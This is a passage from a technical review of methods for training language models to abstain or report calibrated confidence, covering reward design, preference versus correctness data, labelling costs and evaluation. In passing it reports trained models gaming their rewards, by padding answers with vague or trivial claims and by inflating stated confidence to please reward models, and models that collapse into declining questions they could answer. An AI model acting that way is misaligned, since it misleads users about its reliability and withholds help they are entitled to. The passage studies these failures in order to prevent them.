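After training, the share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, and the share above 50% fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. The paper defines these groups by stated confidence but also mentions a language model that sorted errors by their reasoning text, so its exact procedure is unclear. Accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before, 35.8% after), while the calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

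The trained model had a Brier score of 0.17, whereas one that stated 36% every time would have scored about 0.23, so it had learned more than to write low numbers. Kumaran's results describe models before such training, so they shouldn't discourage developers from training the written number. However, Guo and colleagues didn't repeat the commitment test, and a trained number could still follow commitment more closely than correctness.

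They also trained a model to write a marker, "uncertain", in the middle of its reasoning when it doubted a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six factual question sets, training raised the share of wrong answers with the marker from 38% to 59% and accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from better formatting, since the untrained model wrote a proper final answer line only 59% of the time.

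The marker gives less information than a number, but it comes early enough for a program to look up the doubtful fact before the model answers. Guo and colleagues' retrieval system used a probe on the activations around the marker to decide whether to search. With the trained model, the system searched on 88% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 15% with the untrained model.

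## Turning confidence into a decision to answer

Whether a user should see an answer depends on the model's confidence and on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose two people ask the same question, the model is 70% confident in its answer, and a right answer is worth 1 point to each of them. The first is preparing for a pub quiz and loses a quarter of a point from a wrong answer, so seeing the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.25, or about +0.63 points, on average. The second is checking a drug dose and loses 9 points from a wrong answer, so seeing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2 points. The answer threshold, which is the confidence at which seeing the answer is worth 0 points on average, is 20% for the quiz player and 90% for the person checking the dose, so the model should answer the quiz player and tell the other person "I don't know".

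A model trained with an abstention reward applies one threshold to everybody. If that threshold is 50% and the model is 70% confident, it would give both people the answer. If it instead reports its 70% confidence accurately, a simple program can compare that number with each person's threshold to decide whether to show them the answer.

### One threshold or all of them

A short derivation shows why the RLCR reward is twice the average abstention score over all thresholds. To put all users on one scale, let a right answer earn 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. These are the usual scores of +1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, multiplied by 1 − *t*, so answering still pays only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers whenever *q* is at least *t*, it answers for every threshold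 from 0 up to *q* and earns *Y* − *t* each time. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

∫₀^*q* (*Y* − *t*) d*t* = *qY* − *q*²/2

The RLCR reward, *Y* − (*q* − *Y*)², expands to 2*qY* − *q*², because *Y*² equals *Y*. This is twice the average reward across thresholds, and doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. RLCR therefore trains a model as if each question came from a user with a random threshold.

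*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) derives the same result with slightly different scores. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) had already proved for classifiers that the average loss over evenly spread thresholds equals the Brier score.

This also explains why the Brier score squares the gap between confidence and truth. If a model has a 70% chance of being right but states 80%, users with thresholds between 70% and 80% get an answer that loses them points on average. If it states 90%, twice as many users get the wrong decision and each loses twice as much on average, so the total loss is four times as large.

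The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, which may not match what users need. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that it counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for someone who only ever uses one of them. Other weights give other proper scoring rules. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the logarithmic score gives threshold *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1.

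Wu and colleagues tried that weighting, cut off at a small distance ε from each end, which gives a logarithmic score with extra points for a right answer. This version avoids the problem that Damani and colleagues found with the logarithmic score. With the cut-off, a model can gain at most ln((1 − ε)/ε) from an answer that is certain to be wrong, and the averaging adds exactly that many points for a right answer.

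Training needs to give some weight to every confidence threshold, including those nobody will use, though developers can give the important ones more. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier score constant for all confidences below 75%, the threshold they planned to use. Confidence that should have fallen much lower stopped at 74.99%, because lowering it further no longer improved the score. With a stronger pull towards the starting values, it ended above 75%, and the model answered questions it should have declined.

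### A threshold the user can set

Wu and colleagues first tried stating the threshold in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each problem, they drew a random threshold *t* and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The stated threshold hardly changed the model's behavior. The model declined to answer too often when the threshold was zero, and it was still overconfident at the strictest setting.

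They blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, though they didn't test this. In groups without a right answer, the division makes a stated threshold of 10% produce the same update as one of 90%.

In their second design, the model answers every problem and ends its reply with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. The reward is the average over all thresholds, so the training signal is the same as RLCR's. They add the threshold the user can set and evaluate the decisions that follow from it.

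They trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict each reply's reward. Because the critic minimises squared error, its prediction for a finished reply also estimates the chance that the reply is right. They tested this estimate as another source of confidence.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last two columns follow from the published scores, and the final column averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

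| Model and source of confidence | Right when always answering | AUROC | Calibration error | Right answers per wrong one, always answering | The same, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.46 |
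| Qwen3-4B, more weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 2.10 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 2.61 |

Training more than doubled the number of right answers per wrong one once the program could withhold answers, and it didn't reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small model can surpass frontier models at reducing fabrication. They compare the improvement from the fifth column to the sixth, which is a factor of 2.2 for the equal-weights model and 1.2 for GPT-5. That factor equals the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones, so it measures how well confidence separates the two. GPT-5 still gave more right answers per wrong one than any version of the small model, although it had no special training for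 this test and was only asked to state its confidence.

Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions, and it answered only 5.8% correctly. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over. However, the calibration error was 0.46. With a threshold of 50%, the model chose correctly between answering and declining on 54% of the questions, while declining every question would have been correct on 94%. Wu and colleagues say this transfer proves that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The AUROC supports a weaker version of that claim, but a user who relied on the model's stated confidence would still have seen many fabrications. The critic had a higher calibration error of 0.67, despite being the best calibrated on mathematics.

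Confidence that is good enough for deciding whether to answer may not help with choosing between answers. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes one right and one wrong answer to the same question and states 50% confidence in each. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose between the two answers.

### Leaving abstention out of training

Che and colleagues reach the same design from the opposite direction, as a repair for models that learn to decline everything.

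In their simulation with a penalty of 4.5 points, the confidence-trained policy answered 44.2% of the questions, close to the ideal 46.9%, and earned 97% of the best possible score.

The runs that raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 43% to 69% also raised its coverage, from 0.47 to about 0.8 with a threshold of 82%. About 80% of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and it got the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. The paper's description of the starting figure suggests that coverage here counts only the questions the model knew well. If so, the trained model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a coverage of 0.98.

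The result depended on the training settings. With a different optimiser and 3,000 steps instead of 8,000, coverage at 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.60, and the Brier score didn't improve.

The confidence in these runs came from a linear probe that read the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer. The runs therefore don't show whether a confidence number written by the model would work equally well. Wu and colleagues' results with written numbers suggest it might, although their training problems weren't chosen to provoke a collapse.

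### When a trained "I don't know" is more useful

A confidence score is useful only if someone sets a threshold and something compares the score with it, and neither happens in an ordinary conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in passing needs either an answer or a statement that it has none, and may not treat "30%" as a warning. A model trained to abstain can provide that statement without a number. It can also use less compute, because it can decline at once instead of writing a long answer that a program then hides.

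Developers can get some of this convenience from a confidence-trained model by hiding the confidence score and replacing low-confidence answers with "I don't know". They have to choose a threshold for their users, as they do with an abstention reward, but they can change it without retraining the model.

A model trained to abstain doesn't always do so in plain conversation either. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model in half of its training prompts to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model failed on every unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. This is easy to do, but the model still abstains only when instructed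 to.

### Flagging single claims in a long answer

HALT fine-tunes models on long answers with the doubtful parts removed. Wu and colleagues instead keep the full answer and highlight the claims whose confidence is below the user's threshold. They chose this partly because the steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another, so deleting one can make the rest unreadable.

The model gives a confidence for each step it writes, with a short reason for any doubt. The training data labels only the final answer as correct or incorrect, so the method has to combine the step confidences into one number before it can apply the reward. One version multiplies them, and the other takes the lowest.

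Multiplying the confidences of individual steps can give a reasonable confidence for the whole solution even when every step's confidence is wrong. If a model gives each of ten steps 80%, the product is about 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, but the user still sees ten steps marked as fairly safe. If the solution's confidence is instead the minimum of the step confidences, the model can only reach 11% by giving at least one step a confidence that low, which encourages it to identify the weakest step.

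On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging each claim, AUROC for single claims rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. That is a good result for a method trained without labels for individual claims. But the calibration error was still 0.26 with the minimum, so a user who set a threshold of 80% couldn't expect 80% of the unmarked claims to be right.

The critic was not useful for judging single claims, because it estimates whether the final answer will be right. Its estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

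### Rewards for leaving claims out

Other methods train the model to omit doubtful claims, and the reward determines how doubtful a claim must be before the model should drop it. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever that claim is more likely to be right than the average of the others. A model can therefore raise its score by padding an answer with safe trivia. If the model is rewarded only when the whole answer is free of errors, every uncertain claim lowers the expected reward, so something else has to stop the answer from shrinking.

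In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a binary reward based on retrieved documents. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. During training, a search program picks the passages most relevant to the model's response, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them. The reward is 0 if the response contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise.

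"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. By the threshold formula, a model should then answer only if it is certain, but the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps it answering. Under this kind of objective, the best policy removes nearly all the wrong replies and keeps the rest in their original proportions. For example, if the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and declines 10%, the best policy would answer correctly 75% of the time and decline 25%.

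Actual training fell short of that ideal, but it reduced errors much more than right answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on PopQA's factual questions, allowing it to say "I don't know". Errors fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of the questions, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA's science questions, errors fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. (The paper's summary gives the reductions in errors as 44.4% and 21.7%, but they are percentage points.) When the prompt told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

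In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about three quarters of its incorrect claims, but more than a third of the remaining claims were incorrect.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with the share of supported claims as its reward. Its rate of incorrect claims, averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers, fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, compared with 37.5% for the all-or-nothing reward. But its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model rates general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing version scored 53.9. Chen and colleagues found that the model rewarded for its share of supported claims had learned to write irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements, as expected from the threshold argument.

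The all-or-nothing reward has weaknesses too. In a separate test with the drift penalty's weight set at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and the researchers had to triple the weight to prevent this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without that problem, so developers probably have to find a safe weight for each model. The checker also looks only for contradictions, so a fabrication about something the passages don't mention still earns the full reward.

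Wang and colleagues removed the drift penalty and used the reward itself to discourage short answers. For short questions, a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so the answer threshold is 10%. A long answer earns 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. It then loses up to 0.2 each for faulty formatting and for giving little information.

The penalty for thin answers only partly offsets the pressure to be brief. Suppose each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right. A thin answer with five claims is then free of errors 86% of the time and scores about 0.66 after the penalty, while a rich answer with fifteen claims is free of errors 63% of the time and scores 0.63. If the chance per claim rises to 98%, the rich answer scores higher.

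The table shows how Qwen3-4B's answers changed, using averages per answer that follow from the published claim counts and accuracies.

| Test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (biographies from memory) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| LongFact (broad factual questions from memory) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
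| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47.1% → 79.4% |

Training helped most in the biographies, where most of the original claims were unsupported. On LongFact, the model lost about six supported claims to avoid two unsupported ones, and on FACTS Grounding it lost about three to avoid one. That trade is worthwhile only if an error harms a reader at least about three times as much as a correct fact helps. The last column makes the biography results look better than they are, because it counts a refusal as an answer without an error, and the trained model refused about 30% of those questions.

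Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of keeping answers informative. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this didn't increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims, which led to more claims but produced the least accurate answers of the three approaches on all three tests.

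## Calibration data or preference data: cost and evidence

Training a model to abstain or to state its confidence requires a way to judge its answers. Most of the methods so far use correctness labels. Developers who already train assistants on human preferences could use that data too, but it can teach a model when to say "I don't know" only if whoever chooses between the answers knows which ones are true.

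### What one label records

Correctness labels on many similar answers show how often those answers are right, so 600 right answers out of 1,000 support a confidence of 60%. A preference label records only which of two answers a rater chose. A rater shown two of DeepSeek-V3's wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would still have to pick one.

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If *R* is the reward for a reply, then

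P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

A reward gap of 1.1 in favor of answer A means that raters choose A about 75% of the time. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as rewards of 101.1 and 100, and no reward level indicates that an answer is probably true.

A rater who always knew the truth wouldn't remove this limit. Suppose the rater picks the right answer when only one is right and tosses a coin otherwise. If answers of type A are right with probability *p*ₐ and answers of type B, independently, with probability *p*ᵦ, the rater prefers A with probability

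½ + (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)/2

This is 55% both when the two types are right 90% and 80% of the time and when they are right 20% and 10% of the time. A model should probably answer in the first case and decline in the second, but the preferences are identical.

The limit disappears if one of the two replies is "I don't know". A rater who knows the truth prefers a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, so each choice shows whether the answer was right. If the answers are right with probability *p*, their reward under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) higher than that of "I don't know". This difference determines *p* exactly and is positive when *p* exceeds 50%. Whether the rater knows the truth therefore matters more than the format of the data.

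### Reward models that favour high confidence

Raters who can't check an answer have to rely on other signs, such as how sure it sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score a response higher just because it states high confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a dataset that pairs preferred responses with rejected ones, and added a random confidence score to each, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3.

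When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the rejected one in its pair. When the preferred response had a low score and the rejected response a high one, the models ranked the rejected response above the preferred one much more often than they had without scores.

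Since the copies were otherwise identical, the score must have caused the difference. The test is weaker evidence of what human raters prefer. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have generalised from raters' liking for an assured tone, or they may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a high grade for the answer. Leng and colleagues cite earlier findings from Kadavath's group in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, but these also concern overconfidence in trained models and don't directly measure what raters like.

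Leng's group trained Llama-3-8B with PPO in several ways, and the results indicate how much this bias affects a model trained against such a reward. The figures below are averages over their six question sets, for answers given without written reasoning.

| Training | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
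| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

This model's average calibration error fell slightly after ordinary PPO, although the paper says that PPO made calibration worse. The error fell because accuracy rose and the model was already overconfident. Average confidence, inferred from the figures, was about 94% before PPO and 95% after it. But when the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model rated the replies, the bias raised average confidence to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell almost to chance.

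Both remedies reuse existing preference data. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different scores, so that it favours high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the reward *r* for the remaining text, and then calculates

new reward = *r* + 2(*r* − running average of rewards)(*s* − 0.5)

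where *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response whose reward is 1 point above the average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90%, and a response 1 point below the average loses 0.8.

This formula is linear in *s*, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. If a model's responses are 1 point above the average 60% of the time and 1 point below it 40% of the time, the expected adjustment is 0.4(*s* − 0.5), which is highest at full confidence. PPO-C therefore isn't a proper scoring rule. PPO-M has a related weakness, since its training pairs show whether confidence should be high or low but not how high. Consistent with this analysis, both methods lowered the calibration error, but AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, so the models' confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

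### Preference pairs built from correctness labels

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, keep the machinery of preference training but replace the human rater with a check on the answers. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The target model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, answers each question several times, and the pair for that question depends on how many answers are right:

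- If all are right, a right answer is preferred to a refusal.
- If some are right, a right answer is preferred to a wrong one.
- If none is right, a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer.

The middle rule, which covers questions that the model only sometimes gets right, leaves out refusals. The pairs for these questions never show whether the model should answer or decline, so the reward model has to generalise from the easier and harder questions. Wei and colleagues' pairs for direct preference optimisation had a similar gap, because "I don't know" appeared only in pairs for questions that the model had never answered correctly.

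For questions without a reference answer, Xu and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers. If more than half of the samples agreed, the researchers marked an answer as preferred over a refusal. Otherwise, they marked the refusal as preferred. Like the entropy labels in R-Tuning, this method misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

They first trained a reward model on public datasets of helpfulness preferences and then on the new pairs. Before the second step, the model had a strong bias towards answering. It ranked a refusal above a wrong answer only 27.3% of the time on GSM8K problems that the target model couldn't solve, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, on arithmetic questions beyond the target model's ability. Training on the new pairs raised these figures to 64.9% and 84.7%, but it also reduced how often the reward model ranked a right answer above a refusal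 on GSM8K, from 95.0% to 70.6%.

Xu's group then trained the target model with PPO against each reward model, using the same prompts. The version with only helpfulness preferences is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

| Test | RLHF: right / wrong / declined | RLKF: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51.7 / 36.7 / 11.6% | 50.1 / 18.1 / 31.8% |
| Arithmetic | 27.4 / 40.9 / 31.7% | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2% |
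| GSM8K | 17.4 / 57.1 / 25.5% | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6% |

RLKF cut errors by 17 to 29 percentage points and reduced right answers by at most 1.6 points. This is the cleanest comparison available, because the target model, the prompts and the learning method stayed the same. However, the RLKF reward model had extra training on the kinds of question in the tests, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. It shows that adding judgements about knowledge to ordinary preferences helps, but it doesn't show that preferences are useless.

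### An independent comparison

Wei's group included both methods as baselines when they tested their three-way reward. The table gives averages over their four question sets, as right / wrong / declined.

| Setting and model | Untrained | RLHF | RLKF | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9% | 21.8 / 62.5 / 15.7% | 16.5 / 39.1 / 44.4% | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5% |
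| From memory, Llama3.1-8B | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8% | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5% | 24.9 / 34.7 / 40.4% | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5% |
| With documents, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9% | 41.8 / 45.6 / 12.6% | 31.3 / 18.7 / 50.0% | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8% |
| With documents, Llama3.1-8B | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2% | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5% | 37.0 / 35.4 / 27.6% | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8% |

RLHF raised accuracy a little when the models could read documents. It did not help when they answered from memory, and Llama's share of right answers fell 11 points while its error rate rose. Models trained with RLKF had error rates 14 to 27 points lower than those trained with RLHF in every setting, but they usually gave fewer right answers too.

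On CRAG, which the models were trained on, Llama scored slightly better from memory with RLHF than with RLKF (+1.4 against −0.6, counting right minus wrong answers). But on Natural Questions, it scored −37.5 with RLHF and −4.6 with RLKF. Any caution it learned from RLHF apparently didn't carry over to new questions. Wei's paper doesn't describe the reward models or the preference data behind either baseline, so we can't tell from these results which part of the data made the difference. They agree with Xu's results, though, and come from a group with no stake in RLKF.

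The two papers' results conflict on whether to convert correctness labels into preferences. Xu's group also tried PPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 assigned directly by a program. On arithmetic, it got 27.6% right and 32.4% wrong, much worse than RLKF. In Wei's experiments, the direct reward made fewer errors than RLKF and gave more right answers in all four settings. Xu's direct runs used PPO with hand-written rules, while Wei's used GRPO with a language-model judge. The difference in either learning method or grader could explain the conflict. For current models, Wei's result is probably the better guide.

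Correctness checks don't guarantee good preference training either. Gao and colleagues built their own RLKF baseline with direct preference optimisation, using a fixed set of pairs based on how consistent the model's sampled answers were. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions cut its error rate on that dataset from 55.3% to 40.6%. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its correct answers fell from 81.7% to 54.9% and its errors rose from 18.0% to 39.9%.

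### How many correctness labels are enough

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) measured how the quality of confidence estimates depends on the number of graded answers. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was right, using answers to questions from 16 datasets. They tested the predictions on MMLU questions with the answer options removed.

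Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat two methods that don't need graded answers, a form of P(True) and a measure of agreement among ten sampled answers. More labels kept improving the estimates, but the gains shrank after about 5,000, and 1,000 labels worked almost as well as 20,000.

How the labels were used mattered too. On open-ended questions, a probe on the unchanged model did worse than fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. A penalty for drifting from the original model's answers lowered the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside 2,000 graded answers to rescale the estimates, so a developer copying the full procedure would need more than 1,000 graded answers.

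One of their experiments may explain why so few labels help so much. They kept the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the estimator could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. This estimator did about as well as the probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. Part of the task is therefore to learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and that takes far fewer examples than learning to check each fact.

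The estimators' weights were separate from those of the model that wrote the answers, so 1,000 labels may be enough to add a confidence estimate to a model but may not be enough to teach the model itself to abstain. But other methods have worked with similarly small sets. ConfTuner used 2,000 graded answers, and Wei's training set had 656 questions by Pan and colleagues' count, although reinforcement learning grades many answers to each question.

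Unlabelled questions can reduce the need for correctness labels further. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first train a model to predict how consistent its own answers are, which requires sampled answers but no reference answers. They then correct these predictions with a small set of correctness labels. They report near-optimal results with labels for 1,000 of their 560,000 training questions (about 0.18%). On MMLU tasks outside the training data, the two-step method did better than training on correctness labels alone.

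Consistency already ranks many questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, so the labels are mainly needed to show how accurate the answers are at each level of consistency. If a developer sorts 1,000 graded answers by consistency into ten equal groups, the 100 answers in each are enough to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This reduces the number of labels needed but not the computing, since ten samples for each of 560,000 questions would mean generating 5.6 million answers.

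### A budget for 20,000 questions

Wages and computing prices vary too much for one total cost to apply everywhere, so it is more useful to count the work and find the prices at which the decision changes. The table compares collecting 20,000 human preference judgments with automatically grading one answer to each of 20,000 questions, including 1,000 human checks of the grader.

| Work needed | Human comparisons | Graded answers, existing references | Graded answers, new references |
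|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers to write | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Model answers to sample | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Automatic grades | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Human judgements | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Many question sets, including TriviaQA, come with reference answers. With these, calibration data needs 5% as many human judgements as preference data and half as many model answers, so it is cheaper unless automatic grading is very expensive.

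Writing new references can make the graded answers more expensive than the comparisons. Suppose a human comparison and a human check each cost *c*. Ignoring computing costs, the graded answers are cheaper only if a reference costs less than 0.95*c*. If a comparison or a check takes one minute and writing a reliable reference takes five, the comparisons need about 333 hours of work and the graded answers about 1,683.

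But the label-efficiency results suggest that a developer may not need 20,000 references. Writing 1,000 and checking every grade would take about 100 hours at the same speeds. This set is cheaper than 20,000 comparisons if a reference costs less than 19 times as much as a comparison.

That comparison overstates the advantage of calibration data, because preference training can also work with fewer labels. In *ALMA* (2024), researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory trained a base Llama 3 model with 5,000 example answers and 4,000 annotations for the model that judged its responses, and came close to Meta's own Llama3-Instruct on general alignment tests. The calibration data, with its 1,000 references, takes less time to produce than 4,000 comparisons only if a reference takes less than three times as long as a comparison. At one minute per comparison and five per reference, the preference data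 would take about 67 hours and the calibration data 100. The preference total excludes the 5,000 example answers, which any assistant needs for other purposes.

The budget therefore depends on how much a reference answer costs relative to a quick comparison. However, a quick comparison doesn't establish which answer is true. A rater who has to choose the true one must look it up, which adds most of the cost of a reference answer to each comparison. Failing to record the answer as a reference would waste that work.

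Computing takes up more of the budget when each question needs many answers. For 20,000 questions, ten samples per question, as in Cheng's labelling, would mean 200,000 answers and grades. Wei's rule of 256 samples would mean 5.12 million. One pass of reinforcement learning with 32 answers per question, as in the RLCR experiments, needs 640,000 grades. Grading a short factual answer takes only a few lines of input and a yes-or-no output, but with long answers or a large judge model, grading could become the biggest expense.

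The human checks are worth paying for. Kapoor et al. compared three automatic graders with their own judgements on five MMLU subjects. The model's accuracy as graded by simple text matching differed from the human figure by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The average difference was 8.7 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo did the grading and 4.5 when GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy. Opposite mistakes cancel in total accuracy, so the share of wrong labels may have been higher. If a grader overstates accuracy by 8.7 points, a model that learns perfectly from its labels will be overconfident by the same amount.

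A developer who finds a 5% disagreement rate in 1,000 random checks can be fairly sure that the true rate is between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The developer should also check each subject separately, as the philosophy result shows, and look for replies that exploit the grader.

### What can be reused for the next model

Graded answers and labels such as "unknown" describe only the model they were made for, which is partly why labels made for other models worked badly when Cheng and colleagues tried them. Public preference data can't show what a particular target model knows either, because, as Xu's group points out, the responses usually come from several models.

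Questions with reference answers don't depend on the model, so a developer can give them to a new model, grade its answers and get fresh calibration data for the price of the computing. This spreads the cost of writing the references over several generations of models, so an expensive reference is easier to justify than if it were used for only one model. Some references need upkeep, because facts such as record holders and company directors change.

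Confidence estimators can transfer between models better than "unknown" labels, because they judge the question and the answer together. In Kapoor's experiments, an estimator based on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2's own estimator did. One strong estimator might therefore work for several models, including closed ones, with a small set of graded answers to check it on each model. Ranking transfers more reliably than calibration. On programming tasks, training raised the AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B from 0.57 to 0.80, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.41 to 0.46.

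### Where preferences are the right data

Many requests, such as how to tell a friend bad news or how to make a complaint letter firmer, have no reference answer and call for judgement about tone and usefulness. Correctness labels also can't show which of two true explanations is clearer, or whether a model that doesn't know an answer declines curtly or suggests where to look.

Preference training does improve general quality. In Leng's experiments, ordinary PPO raised Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 7.34 to 8.00 out of 10, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, from 10.0 to 14.6. The model trained with the corrected reward model scored 8.05 and 14.1, so reducing overconfidence caused little or no loss in general quality.

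Most developers will therefore want both kinds of data. PPO-C removes the confidence score from a response before the reward model scores it. A developer could keep the two kinds of data separate in the same way, using the preference model to score the remaining text and correctness labels to score the confidence wherever a reference answer exists.

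## Testing whether the training worked

Training a model to abstain usually reduces both its right and wrong answers, so accuracy alone can't show whether the training helped. Developers should test the finished model on questions kept out of training and mark each reply as right, wrong or abstained. They should decide beforehand how to grade hedged guesses and half-right answers, because lenient grading makes a model look more honest than it is. They should also test with and without a prompt that permits "I don't know", since the model that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained abstained only when the prompt told it to.

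### Two models on 100 questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. A's coverage is 100%, and 40% of its answers are wrong. B's coverage is 60%, and 10 of its 60 answers, or about 17%, are wrong.

A wins on accuracy by 60 to 50. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error costs λ points, A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 50 − 10λ. B is therefore ahead when

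50 − 10λ > 60 − 40λ, or λ > 1/3

If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, B wins by 40 points to 20. If it loses three times as many, B's score falls to 20 and A's to −60. A gave 40 more answers than B, which brought 10 more right answers and 30 more errors. Only a quarter of the extra answers were therefore right, which matches the 25% answer threshold that corresponds to a penalty of one third.

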